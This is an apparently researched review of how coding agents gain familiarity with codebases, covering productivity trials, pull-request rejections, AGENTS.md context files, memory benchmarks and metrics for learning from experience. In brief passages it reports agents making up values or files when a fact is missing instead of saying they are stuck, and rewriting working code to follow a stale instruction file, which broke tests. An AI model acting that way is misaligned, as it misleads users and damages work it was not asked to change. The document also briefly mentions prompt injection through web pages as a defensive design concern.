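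Having an agent explore the code again for each task costs little, at least on smaller jobs. In September 2026, Kryukov and Petrov (2026) tested models on tasks in Rails, another framework for building websites. Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 58 of 63 runs. The 63 runs cost $75 in total, or about $1.19 each, and the median run took 5.4 minutes. Exploration accounts for only part of that. A run on a million-line project might cost several times more and still be much cheaper than an hour of an experienced developer's time. The agent missing relevant information is probably a bigger problem than the cost of exploration.

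### The 2025 METR trial

If unwritten knowledge matters, AI should be least useful to developers who know their code very well. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a randomised trial with such developers in early 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, which recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The projects were about ten years old and averaged over 1.1 million lines of code.

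The developers listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed AI for 136 tasks and prohibited it for the other 110. When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool or none. Most used the editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They reported their own working time, including any changes that reviewers asked for, and METR paid them $150 an hour.

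The researchers measured the effect as:

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

The researchers estimated that tasks took 19% longer with AI (S = 0.19). The raw averages gave 34%, partly because the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder, which the researchers corrected for. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of 39% and 38%, respectively.

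Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible causes and found some evidence for five. Developers were too optimistic about AI, so they used it when it didn't help. They already knew their projects very well. The projects were large and complex. The AI's output was unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. The AI also lacked the developers' unwritten knowledge of the code.

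The evidence for that last cause is developers' comments. One said that the AI often acted like a new contributor and made edits in the wrong place. Another knew that a particular line had to stay because of a "weird case of backwards compatibility" in the data. The model lacked this information, and the developer said it was very hard to convey. These are good examples of tacit familiarity, but the researchers never varied how much context the AI had, so we don't know how much of the 19% slowdown came from this cause.

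AI slowed developers down more on types of tasks they had done before, which is slight further evidence that familiarity mattered, although the researchers warn that the groups were small. This difference could arise even if the AI lacked no relevant information, because a developer who already knows the fix may finish before the AI produces an answer. Experienced developers also have gaps in their knowledge that search can fill. One developer asked Cursor how the project tested deprecations (features due for removal), and it found a helper function that the developer hadn't known existed.

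### METR's follow-up

The trial is now out of date because its models are far behind current ones. METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The results, published in February (METR, 2026), cover more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
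| Second trial, 10 of the same developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR considers the new figures unreliable, mainly because some developers and tasks were missing from the study. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would otherwise take twenty. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, and some developers worked with several agents at once, which made their hours hard to count.

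These gaps probably hide some of the benefit of AI. METR thinks developers were likely faster with AI by early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much faster. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) estimates a speedup of about 20% when it tries to account for the missing tasks and developers, but its author deliberately chose assumptions that favor large speedups. METR plans to try shorter and more intensive experiments, fixed tasks, and trials that assign each developer to work entirely with or without AI.

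The ten returning developers presumably knew their code at least as well as before, and the new models had no more access to their unwritten knowledge than the old ones did. If AI did start to save them time, better models made up for some of the missing knowledge or made it matter less. The original 19% slowdown therefore can't be used to measure how much tacit familiarity matters.

### Changes that pass the tests and still get refused

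Developers usually propose changes to an open-source project through pull requests, which the project's maintainers review and either merge or reject. A rejected pull request that passed the tests may reveal a rule that the tests don't cover, or it may just contain a bug.

METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects to review 296 changes written by agents, most of which had passed the tests, and 47 human changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change. They accepted only 68% of the human changes. After adjusting for this, METR found that the maintainers would reject about half of the agents' passing changes.

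METR recorded the main reason for each rejection. Some changes didn't solve the problem or broke other code, errors that the tests had missed. Others had poor code quality, which includes breaking the project's own standards but also writing more code than necessary, which a reviewer on any project might object to. It isn't clear how many of the rejected changes would have been accepted if the agents had known the project better. The agents also had only one attempt, while people normally revise their work after a review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

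Yu and colleagues come closer to measuring local conventions. They linked design rules to 495 real problems in six projects, for a total of 1,787 links. In Django, for example, reviewers wanted a file-locking function to catch only one type of error, because catching a broader type could break older code that relied on it. An agent caught the broader type. On the problems from Django and SymPy, a mathematics library, agents passed the tests 70% to 77% of the time, but only 36% to 45% of the changes that passed followed every rule that applied. The rest include changes to which none of the rules applied, so not all of them are violations. Whether a change passed the tests was almost unrelated to whether it followed the rules. Some human-written changes that the projects had accepted also broke rules, so perfect compliance isn't a realistic standard.

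The line between an error and a breach of convention isn't always clear. The distinct() fix broke a design rule, but it was also wrong on PostgreSQL. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the code worked. The paper comes from Cognition, which sells a coding agent and asked maintainers to define what they would merge. In one task, the agent had to create a function called LOG_WARNING() and use it for all warnings. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and printed the others directly. The output was identical, but if somebody later changed where LOG_WARNING() sends its text, the first line of each of these warnings would go to one place and the rest to another. A maintainer would refuse this, but a careful programmer could have avoided it without ever having seen the project.

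Opus 4.8 had the highest score in June, with 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks. That score is weak evidence of how today's models perform, and Cognition's public leaderboard has since moved to version 2.0 of the test, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*.

*Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of agents' attempts to make real programs faster, gives a clearer case of missing knowledge. One agent tried to add a way to store results for reuse, and a maintainer closed its pull request within 90 minutes because the project's query system already did this. No test in the pull request could have revealed the duplication. A different test in the study allowed 100 milliseconds for a job that took about 4 milliseconds without the fix, so it passed either way.

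In everyday use, pull requests from coding agents are often rejected for more mundane reasons. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) classified 600 rejected pull requests from agents and found that 17% had failed automated builds or tests. Maintainers said they didn't want the feature in only 4% of cases, for example because it didn't suit the project's goals. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) also reports cases where nobody responded before a deadline or the agent hit a usage limit.

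These counts may miss many breaches of unwritten rules, because maintainers often don't explain their rejections. In *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026), 38.8% of the rejections had no stated reason. Sorting 326 unmerged fixes into 12 kinds of failure took about 100 hours in *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (Alam, Mondal and Roy, 2026). *Agentic Synthesis against Counterexample-Supplemented Sketches* (2026) points out that if a team's reason for refusing a change stays in conversation, nothing in the repository can stop the next agent from proposing the same change.

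Review doesn't catch everything either. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) tracked merged code in 182 repositories. After the merge, developers changed agents' code about as often as human code, but a larger share of the changes to agents' code were corrections. Possible reasons include missing local knowledge, ordinary bugs, and less careful review.

### How much of this knowledge is really unwritten?

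Django's developers recorded the failure of distinct() in a ticket when they removed it, years before the final fix. An agent that searched the project's records for earlier attempts could have found that warning. Much of the knowledge that people call tacit may also be written down, in commit logs (the record of each saved change), bug reports and code reviews. Longer contexts let an agent read more of these records.

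Yu and colleagues took all their rules from such records. Their software extracted suggestions and the reasons for them from reviewers' comments on pull requests, checked whether the code had changed to match, and grouped suggestions about the same problem. It produced 10,885 rules, only some of which are used in the 1,787 links. Two experienced developers checked a sample of 374 rules and judged 90.4% of them valid.

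This knowledge is harder to use than a manual, because a single comment can mix several concerns and a rule can be scattered across several pull requests. Some of the rules came from the review of the same fix that the agent was trying to write, so they might not have been on record when the work began. The human who wrote that fix may have learned them from the reviewers too.

The researchers also gave agents the rules relevant to each problem, so that they didn't have to search for them, and asked them to revise their first attempt. The share of changes that broke a rule fell from 37% to 31% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 40% to 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. After revising, all but one of the models passed fewer tests. Some of the remaining violations may be mistakes by the AI judges, which agreed with human experts about 81% of the time. But agents, like Naur's group B, seem to get the design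 wrong sometimes even when they have the right document.

Mining old reviews can't recover knowledge that nobody wrote down, so it can't show how much is missing from the record. The METR developer who kept one line of code because of some odd old data may never have had a reason to mention it, since nobody else had been about to delete the line until an AI tried to help.

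## Can notes and past work give a coding agent familiarity with a codebase?

Notes and past work can give a coding agent some of what an experienced developer knows, but the measured benefits are small so far. Although agents follow written notes closely, the notes barely change how many tasks they solve. A summary of an earlier fix helps more if someone gives the agent the right one, but agents usually fail to find it on their own.

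### How a context file reaches the model

The usual place for notes is a context file such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites a census that found agent instructions in 26.3% of 22,854 popular GitHub repositories. A typical file contains a description of the project, the locations of its main parts, the commands for building and testing it, and some style rules.

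Xu and Wu (2026) report in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* that Claude Code's harness puts the instruction file in a message right after Anthropic's own instructions and tells the model to follow it "exactly as written". Codex uses a similar but less emphatic message.

The project's code enters the context only as tool output, when the agent opens a file. Developers train models to rank tool output below instructions, so that malicious text hidden in a web page can't take over the agent. As a side effect, an outdated line in a context file can outrank the code it describes.

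### Do context files help agents solve tasks?

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested four coding agents on two sets of Python tasks. The first set was 300 SWE-bench tasks from projects without context files. The second was 138 new tasks from 12 less-known projects whose developers had written context files, averaging 641 words. An AI agent wrote the descriptions and tests for the new tasks, and the researchers checked them by hand.

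Each agent tried each task once with no context file and once with a file it had generated using the command its maker recommends. On the new tasks, it also tried once with the developers' file. These are the shares of the new tasks that the agents solved:

| Model | No file | Generated file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
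| GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |
| Average | 59.6% | 57.8% | 62.0% |

The developers' files beat the generated ones by about four percentage points, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Neither kind gave clearly different results from having no file. On the SWE-bench tasks, generated files changed the average by half a point. The generated files raised the cost per task by 20% to 23%, and the developers' files raised it by about 19%.

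The context files did affect how the agents worked. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python packages, agents used it 1.6 times per task, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when the file didn't mention it. Agents given the files also ran more tests and read more of the code, which explains much of the extra cost. But a description of the project's layout didn't noticeably reduce the number of steps they took to reach a file that needed changing. GPT-5.1 mini even spent steps searching for the context file and rereading it when it was already in its context.

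The results were weak partly because agents could find much of the same information elsewhere. When the researchers deleted the projects' other documentation, generated files raised success by 2.7% on average and did better than the developers' files. (They left Claude Code out of this test to save money.) A project with no other documentation may therefore benefit from a generated file.

The tests only checked whether the code worked, so an agent's score stayed the same if a context file led it to write a fix that maintainers would accept instead of one that merely passed. Yu and colleagues found that passing the tests was almost unrelated to following a project's design rules, so this experiment could miss much of the benefit of knowing a project well.

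### Studies that found larger benefits

Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, ran Codex on 124 small changes from ten projects, with and without the developers' AGENTS.md file. With the file, the median time fell from 98.6 to 70.3 seconds and the median amount of text the model produced fell by 16.6%. This seems to contradict the extra steps that Gloaguen and colleagues found, but Lulla and colleagues used smaller tasks, with at most 100 changed lines, and selected files that covered the project's structure and conventions. They also didn't test whether the changes were correct, so faster wrong answers would have improved these figures too.

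*Probe-and-Refine Tuning of Repository Guidance for Coding Agents* (Shepard and Albrecht, 2026) argues that the benefit of a repository guidance file depends on how it is made. In the paper's method, a model invents ten bugs for a project, tries to fix them, judges its attempts and revises the file to prevent the failures it found. It repeats this for three to five rounds. A small open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, solved 25.5% of a set of SWE-bench tasks with no file, 28.3% with the initial file and 33.0% with the revised one.

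The improvement is real, but it may be weak evidence about stronger agents. The share of usable fixes that were correct stayed at about 59%, so the revised file mainly helped the model submit a usable fix on more tasks. Nearly half the added lines were general procedure, such as writing down the name of the failing test before fixing it. A leading model with far more context than this one's 16,000 tokens would need less help to finish.

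Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, tested newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, and found that context files had no clear effect on success. But with at most 17 tasks, the study had only a 57% chance of detecting even a 30-point effect. Khatri also examined four tasks that agents had narrowly failed and concluded that the agents lacked skill rather than information. In one, the correct solution renewed a login token before it expired, while the agent's solution waited for a failure and then retried. A maintainer might call that a lack of familiarity, since someone who knew the project could have known which approach it needed.

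### Facts that an agent can't easily work out

Files help most when they contain something the agent couldn't otherwise find out. Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) tested an extreme case of this in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* by inventing four software libraries. They asked models to update code from the first version of each library to the second, which meant meeting 12 requirements. In 154 attempts without the rules or any files to consult, no model met any of the requirements. When the prompt included the rules and the old code, 299 of 300 attempts met at least nine requirements and 213 met all 12.

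So the models had enough programming skill and lacked only facts. Real agents can open files and run tests, so they rarely lack this much information. But the same researchers found that a model missing a necessary fact often guessed a value or made up a file. Some models always reported being stuck and others never did, so a user can't count on the agent to ask for the missing fact.

A more ordinary example comes from Opshin, one of the projects in Khatri's study. Its context file warns that the full set of tests takes more than 20 minutes. Without the file, Claude ran the full set 3.7 times per attempt on average, and with the file it ran it 2.4 times. The average time per attempt fell from 45 minutes to 34. An agent could discover that the tests are slow, but only by waiting for them. (This result comes from a handful of tasks, and Codex showed no similar saving.)

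Gloaguen and colleagues recommend leaving out generated files for now and including only requirements that the agent can't find elsewhere, such as unusual conventions. This advice seems right for a well-documented project.

### When the notes go out of date

The more closely an agent follows its notes, the more harm an outdated note can do. According to Xu and Wu, an automated check of 356 public repositories flagged 23% of them for having context files that refer to code that no longer exists. In 441 company repositories, 73.8% of the context files had not changed since they were first saved.

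Xu and Wu built 40 small projects in which the context file and the code followed opposite conventions. For example, the file might tell the agent to report progress with print() while all the existing code used a logging system. Claude Code and Codex each added a feature to every project, and they followed the file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code mentioned the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but mostly followed the file. Codex rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those.

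The share of the agent's choices that matched the existing code rose from 4.2% to 91.4% when one sentence was added to the user's instructions, telling the agent to follow the code over the documentation when the two disagreed. This fix could backfire when a team has just adopted and documented a new convention but hasn't converted its old code, because the agent would keep writing in the old style.

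Outdated facts tend to do less damage than outdated rules, because the agent runs into an error and can look for the right answer. Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues studied three real cases in *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026). In one, developers had moved some tests to a new folder without updating the test command in AGENTS.md. Agents used the old command in 78 of 80 runs. It ran no tests, but the system reported success because of how the agents had shortened the command's output. As a result, the agent's first check of its fix tested nothing in 19 of 40 runs with Claude Sonnet 5.5.

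The agents nearly always recovered and fixed the bug. Claude needed about two more actions per run than with a correct command, an increase of a third. Deleting the line didn't save Claude any effort, because it then had to work out how to run the tests. No agent corrected the file, so what it had learned was lost, and an agent starting work the next day would have had to repeat the extra work.

Outdated documentation can mislead an agent without causing an obvious error. *Codified Context* (2026), an account of using agents on a complex codebase, describes an agent that relied on an outdated document and used old data fields to calculate damage in a combat system. The code looked correct, and the mistake was only found in testing. The project now runs a script at the start of each session that warns the agent when code has changed but its documentation hasn't.

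### Do solutions to earlier issues help with later ones?

Records of past work could supply information that nobody thought to put in a context file. SWE-Bench-CL (Joshi, Chowdhury and Uysal, 2025) tests this by giving an agent issues from one repository in chronological order, so that it can carry lessons from each issue to the next. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) object in *Continual Learning Bench* that success rates on SWE-Bench-CL are already close to the maximum. If an agent solves 95 of 100 issues without memory, memory can add at most five. Each issue also counts only as solved or unsolved, so the agent gets no credit for reaching the same fix in half the time.

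Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE Context Bench*, used harder issues. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempt 1,100 tasks and saved a full record of each attempt. They then found 376 other issues that the developers' own discussions linked to those tasks or to each other. On a subset of 99 linked issues, they compared several ways of giving the agent its past work:

| What the agent had | Issues solved, out of 99 |
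|---|---|
| Nothing from earlier tasks | 26 |
| All the full records, to search by itself | 26 |
| The full record of the linked task | 27 |
| All the summaries, to search by itself | 22 |
| The summary of the linked task | 34 |

The agent benefited from the right summary but hardly at all from the right full record. The useful part of a full record may have been hard to pick out, since full records averaged about 25,600 tokens and summaries 217. When the agent searched the summaries by itself, it found the right one only 36% of the time and solved fewer issues than with no past work. Separate memory tools did somewhat better, with the best, Supermemory, reaching 30.

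The gain from 26 to 34 probably overstates the benefit. On all 376 issues, the right summary raised the same model's success rate from 19.7% to 23.4%, and the other four models improved by one to five percentage points. The developers had resolved at least 113 of these issues with the same change as the earlier task, so in those cases the agent had already worked on practically the same problem. But the researchers kept records of failed attempts, so some of the "right" summaries may have described a fix that didn't work. Summaries of fixes that developers had accepted might help more.

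### The Codebase Adaptation task

Asawa and colleagues built a task that gives credit for speed, since an agent familiar with the codebase should finish sooner. The agent fixes 19 real bugs. The first nine are in Tablib, a Python library for handling tables of data, and the other ten are in Tenacity, which retries operations that fail. For each bug, the agent gets a fresh copy of the project as it was before the fix, works through a command line, and submits a change, which hidden tests check.

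The agent isn't told how the project is organised, but one that learns from experience could discover which files hold the main logic, which test commands work and how the maintainers usually structure a fix. By the fourth Tablib bug, for instance, it should know that most of the logic is in core.py and the matching tests are in test_core.py. When the work moves to Tenacity, it has to set those details aside and keep only its general debugging habits. The researchers chose each project's bugs from within a single year to keep this knowledge relevant.

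A solved bug scores:

r = 1 − (steps to solve − 1) ÷ 40

An agent that finishes in nine steps scores 0.8, and one that takes 29 steps scores 0.3. An agent scores 0 if its fix fails or it runs out of steps. The highest possible total is 19, for solving every bug in a single step.

The top-ranked system in the benchmark as a whole was Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its entire history kept in context. The paper describes its curves on this task, with and without earlier experience, as overlapping. Yet the published totals show a gain (its score with experience minus its score without it) of 2.7 points:

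| System | With experience | Without | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, full history | 9.76 | 7.05 | 2.71 |
| GPT-5.4, Mem0 memory | 11.11 | 8.13 | 2.98 |
| GPT-5.4, ACE memory | 11.58 | 10.00 | 1.58 |
| GPT-5.4, full history | 10.14 | 9.45 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4, Codex | 7.45 | 8.25 | −0.80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, full history | 5.13 | 6.68 | −1.55 |

A gain of 2.7 points over 19 bugs is only 0.14 per bug, which is easy to miss on a graph where some bugs are much harder than others. Some of the gain may also be luck. The researchers ran each system several times with experience (except Codex) but only once without it, and their margins of error for the gain don't include the uncertainty in that single run. The four GPT-5.4 systems in the table scored from 8.13 to 10.00 without experience. Differences in their harnesses could explain part of that range, but it is wide enough to make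 any one gain doubtful. Across all 12 systems tested, the average gain was about 0.6 points, and four systems did worse with experience.

The agents may have failed to learn, or they may have had little left to gain. Claude scored 7 out of 19 without experience, which left 12 points to gain under the formula, but familiarity couldn't have earned all of them. Someone who knew Tablib by heart would still need several steps to open the file, change it, run the tests and submit. And if a bug is beyond the model's ability, knowing where the code is won't help. The total also combines speed and success, so a gain of 2.7 could come from saving about six steps per bug, or from solving four more bugs at 0.7 points each with no time saved.

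The most likely explanation is that knowing the layout of these libraries doesn't help much. Both are fairly small, with readable names, and models have probably seen their code in training, so an agent without experience can quickly find what it needs. All 12 systems gained on the benchmark's database task, where the column names are deliberately obscure. This suggests the systems can reuse facts that are hard to rediscover. A fairer test of familiarity with code would use a large private codebase and have an experienced maintainer fix the same bugs, to show how much knowing the code can help.

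### How much of this knowledge can notes carry?

Some tacit familiarity with a codebase is easy to write down once somebody thinks of it. In the Django example, a one-line note that distinct() had failed on PostgreSQL would probably have steered the agent away from it. There is strong evidence that agents act on such notes, even when the notes are wrong.

But Yu and colleagues extracted thousands of design rules, which suggests that a project accumulates far more of these facts than a context file can hold. Most would have to stay in storage until needed, and agents are bad at finding the right one. A search might find the note about distinct(), which shares words with the bug report, but it could easily miss the rule about Django's file-locking function.

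The problems that remain when an agent has good notes and good retrieval are harder to measure. Even with the right summary, Claude failed 65 of the 99 issues that Zhu and colleagues gave it, but many of those may have been difficult anyway. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) tested familiarity more directly by having agents extend projects over several rounds of requests. The rate at which agents reused their own earlier code fell from 83.9% to 69.1%, even though they had seen that code. By the fifth round, half of the projects contained code that repeated something the agent had already written, though the share of tests passed had barely changed. Naur's group B similarly failed to use what the compiler already provided.

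## How can learning from experience be measured separately from ability?

Researchers usually separate learning from ability by running the same system on the same tasks with and without its earlier experience. In a stateful run, the system keeps its experience from earlier tasks, while in a stateless run it starts each task afresh. The gain is the difference between the two scores, and Asawa and colleagues used this measure for the Tablib and Tenacity bugs.

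### Why a rising score can mislead

As with the twenty quarterly reports, an agent's score may rise only because the later tasks are easier. A flat score is just as hard to interpret, because an agent whose tasks keep getting harder has to improve to keep the same score.

Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Learn2Play Bench*, point out that an agent that gets better at a familiar kind of task may only be recalling knowledge from its training. To avoid this, they wrote 20 text games with hidden rules that a player is unlikely to guess. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted, but working hard does not.

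A second attempt can raise an agent's score even if the agent learns nothing. If it solves a task half the time, it will succeed at least once in two independent attempts 75% of the time. *Continual Learning Exam*, which has 600 levels of professional work, compares the share of levels an agent passes on its first submission with the share it passes when it can revise failed work once after diagnostic feedback. The increase therefore includes any levels the agent would have passed on a second try without feedback.

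Li and colleagues tested a control agent that kept nothing from one game to the next. With the model Kimi K3, it averaged 31.9 points, but its best score in each series of five or ten games averaged 54.7. Anyone who looked only at the best scores might wrongly conclude that the agent had gained over 20 points by learning.

### Gain

For task t, Asawa and colleagues define the gain as:

gₜ = rₜ(stateful) − rₜ(stateless)

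where r is the score. In one of their tasks, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database and scores more for using fewer queries. One question asks how many purchases in the electronics section were verified. An agent that remembers from earlier questions that the column is called "vrf" needs one query out of an allowance of 15, which scores 1 − 1/15 ≈ 0.93. An agent without that experience might need three, which scores 0.80. The gain is 0.13, and it doesn't matter whether the question was easy, because both runs faced the same one.

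The stateless score needs to be measured as carefully as the stateful one, because a single unusually low baseline run makes any system look like a good learner. *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents* (2026) guards against this by averaging five stateless runs. However, it uses one plain baseline for every learning method that runs on the same model, while Asawa and colleagues compare each system with its own stateless score.

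The choice of baseline can change the ranking. On the 19 bugs, the memory tool Mem0 gained more than ACE when each was compared with its own baseline (2.98 points against 1.58). When both are compared with the 9.45 that the same model scored with a plain harness and no experience, ACE gained more (2.13 points against 1.66). With a shared baseline, a memory tool's measured gain includes the effect of everything else in its harness, such as better instructions.

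Comparing a system with itself has a different weakness: a system can gain a lot by starting from a very low baseline. In a task about a fictional disease, agents estimate patients' survival from a series of partial studies. Of the 12 systems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the worst score with experience but the largest gain, because its score without experience was even lower. Asawa and colleagues therefore publish scores alongside gains.

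### Normalised gain

A gain of 0.10 is modest for a system that starts at 0.20, but it may be all that was available to a system that starts at 0.80. Normalised gain divides the average gain by the room left for improvement:

ĝ = (r_sf − r_sl) ÷ (r_max − r_sl)

Here r_sf and r_sl are the average stateful and stateless scores, and r_max is the highest possible average score. Asawa and colleagues took the measure from education research and cite Richard Hake's 1998 survey of about six thousand physics students.

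The invented examples below all have r_max = 0.90.

| System | Without experience | With experience | Gain | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 25% |
| B | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.04 | 20% |
| B, with a slightly better result | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.06 | 30% |
| C, close to the ceiling | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.01 | 50% |
| C, after an unlucky run | 0.88 | 0.85 | −0.03 | −150% |
| A, if experience does harm | 0.30 | 0.15 | −0.15 | −25% |
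| B, if experience does the same harm | 0.70 | 0.55 | −0.15 | −75% |

System B scores higher than System A throughout, so an employer choosing between them today would still want B. But B has learned less, both in points gained and as a share of the points it had left to gain (its normalised gain). If B had gained another two hundredths, its normalised gain would have exceeded A's, even though it would still have gained less than half as many points. Whether that would count as more learning depends on whether the last few points are harder to gain than the first few, which the formula doesn't measure.

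The ratio becomes unstable near the ceiling. C has only 0.02 of room, so a change of 0.01 moves its result by 50 percentage points, and if C started at r_max, the formula would divide by zero. The ratio also treats harm unevenly. Perfect learning scores 100%, but negative scores have no matching limit, and a loss of 0.15 lowers B's score three times as much as A's. When researchers average normalised gain over several tasks, one bad result on a task with a high baseline can cancel real learning on the others.

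The evaluator also has to choose r_max, the ceiling. Asawa's poker task uses a sensible one, the average winnings of a simulated expert who knows each opponent's strategy but not the hidden cards. For the 19 bugs, the ceiling is one step per bug, which no one could reach. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history achieved about 23% of the improvement possible under that ceiling. If the ceiling were nine steps per bug (r_max = 0.80), the same result would be 33%.

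### Comparing first and last attempts

Li and colleagues measure improvement over repeated games, without subtracting a baseline. Their learning gain, which is different from Asawa's gain, is the average score in the last few games minus the average in the first few. They use two games at each end of a series of five, and three at each end of a series of ten. Their learning slope comes from fitting a straight line to all the scores:

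yₜ = β₀ + β₁t + εₜ

where yₜ is the score in game t, εₜ is the part of the score the line doesn't explain, and the slope β₁ is the average number of points added per game.

These measures are easy to calculate, but they can undervalue fast learners. Suppose one agent scores 20, 80, 80, 80 and 80, and another scores 20, 40, 60, 60 and 60. Both have a learning gain of 30, because the first agent's early success raises its starting average. Their slopes differ only slightly, at 12 and 10 points per game. An agent that worked out the rules during its first game and scored 80 every time would get zero on both measures.

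The attempts may also differ in difficulty. Half of the games keep the same characters and layout every time, so an agent could repeat a winning series of moves without understanding the hidden rule. The other half keep the rule but change the visible details, which tests understanding better, but some versions may be harder than others. When Claude Opus 5 played with no memory of earlier games, its learning gain was −5.1. Forgetting can't explain that drop, so it must come from chance or harder versions. A difference of a few points in learning gain is therefore weak evidence that one agent learns better than another.

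A straight line is also a poor fit for progress that starts quickly and then slows. *EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's Seed team, follows models through 12 hours of work on 134 tasks and fits this curve to their average scores:

S(t) = S_max ÷ (1 + (t_mid ÷ t)^β)

S_max is the level that the curve approaches, t_mid is the time it takes to get halfway there, and β controls the curve's shape. Claude Opus 4.8 has an S_max of 0.55 and gets halfway in 0.8 hours. GLM 5.1 has a higher S_max, 0.63, but takes 4.8 hours to get halfway. The formula puts Claude well ahead after 12 hours, at about 0.51 against 0.38, so GLM's higher S_max is a prediction about longer times that nobody measured. The curve fits very well, but that doesn't show that the models are learning, because an agent that simply gets more done in 12 hours than in one would also produce a rising curve.

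### Stability and plasticity

A single score for learning can obscure the difference between plasticity, which is how well a system adapts to its current situation, and stability, which is how well it retains useful lessons when the situation changes. An assistant might master one client's accounts within a week, then mishandle the next client's by applying the same rules.

Asawa and colleagues divide each task sequence into phases, such as a run of poker hands against one type of opponent. At the first task of a phase, a system has only its older experience to draw on. They count the gain on those opening tasks as stability and the rest as plasticity:

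stability = f × (r_sf − r_sl on opening tasks) ÷ (r_max − r_sl overall)

plasticity = (1 − f) × (r_sf − r_sl on other tasks) ÷ (r_max − r_sl overall)

Here f is the share of tasks that open a phase, and the two parts add up to the normalised gain. Their sales-forecasting task has 12 rounds in three phases, so f is 0.25. Suppose a system averages 0.40 out of a possible 1.00 without experience. If experience lowers its score by 0.20 in each opening round and raises it by 0.40 in each of the others, its stability is about −8%, its plasticity is 50% and its normalised gain is 42%. The total looks good even though the system does worse than it would without experience every time conditions change.

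The poker task has 120 hands in five phases, and only the opening hand of each phase counts toward stability. A player who gained equally on every hand would therefore get only about 4% of the total gain from stability. On the first of those five opening hands, the player has no experience to carry over. A low stability figure may therefore reflect the schedule more than the system.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, also use the terms "plasticity" and "stability", but define them differently. They keep an agent's weights fixed and train it on blocks of 50 tasks, each covering one kind of task. At the end of each block, they freeze the agent's notes and instructions and test it on separate tasks of every kind in the sequence. Plasticity is how much the agent has improved on a kind of task by the end of that kind's block, compared with the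 starting system. Stability is a penalty that combines damage to performance on kinds of task the agent hasn't practised yet with forgetting of kinds it practised earlier.

One of their sequences shows why the separate tests are useful. In the first block, users leave out necessary details, so the agent has to ask for them. In the second, users supply everything, and needless questions lower the agent's score. With GEPA, a method that rewrites an agent's instructions after feedback, accuracy on the first kind of task rose from 53.8% to 69.3% during the first block, then fell to 56.3% by the end of the second. A before-and-after comparison would show an improvement of 2.5 points but miss the 13 points that the agent gained and then lost.

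In this version stability can never be above zero. If practice on one kind of task helps with another, the agent gets no stability credit for it. Chance also pushes the figure down, because random dips below the starting score count as damage while random rises above it are ignored. An agent that never changed would therefore probably score slightly below zero. The figures can't be compared with Asawa's, where stability is positive if old lessons help.

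### What a fair sequence of tasks needs

These formulas can measure learning only if the sequence of tasks contains something to learn. Asawa and colleagues set three conditions for their tasks. The system must start well below the best possible score, and general training shouldn't be able to close the gap. The tasks must share some hidden structure, such as an opponent's habits or the layout of a codebase. Earlier tasks must also produce feedback or observations that help with later ones.

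Their radio task meets these conditions. An agent receives 90 scans of a band of frequencies and has to report every transmitter that uses the band, including any that are currently silent. No agent, however capable, can detect a silent transmitter from one scan. Without earlier scans, all 12 systems scored almost exactly the same, about 0.22 out of 1, so differences between them in the stateful runs came from how well they used earlier scans.

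The disease task is less convincing. Agents get no score between studies and have to work out what to keep by comparing the studies. Experts judged the pattern learnable, but no system found much of it. That could mean the systems learn badly, or the task gives them too little to learn from. Having a group of people attempt the task would help settle which explanation is right.

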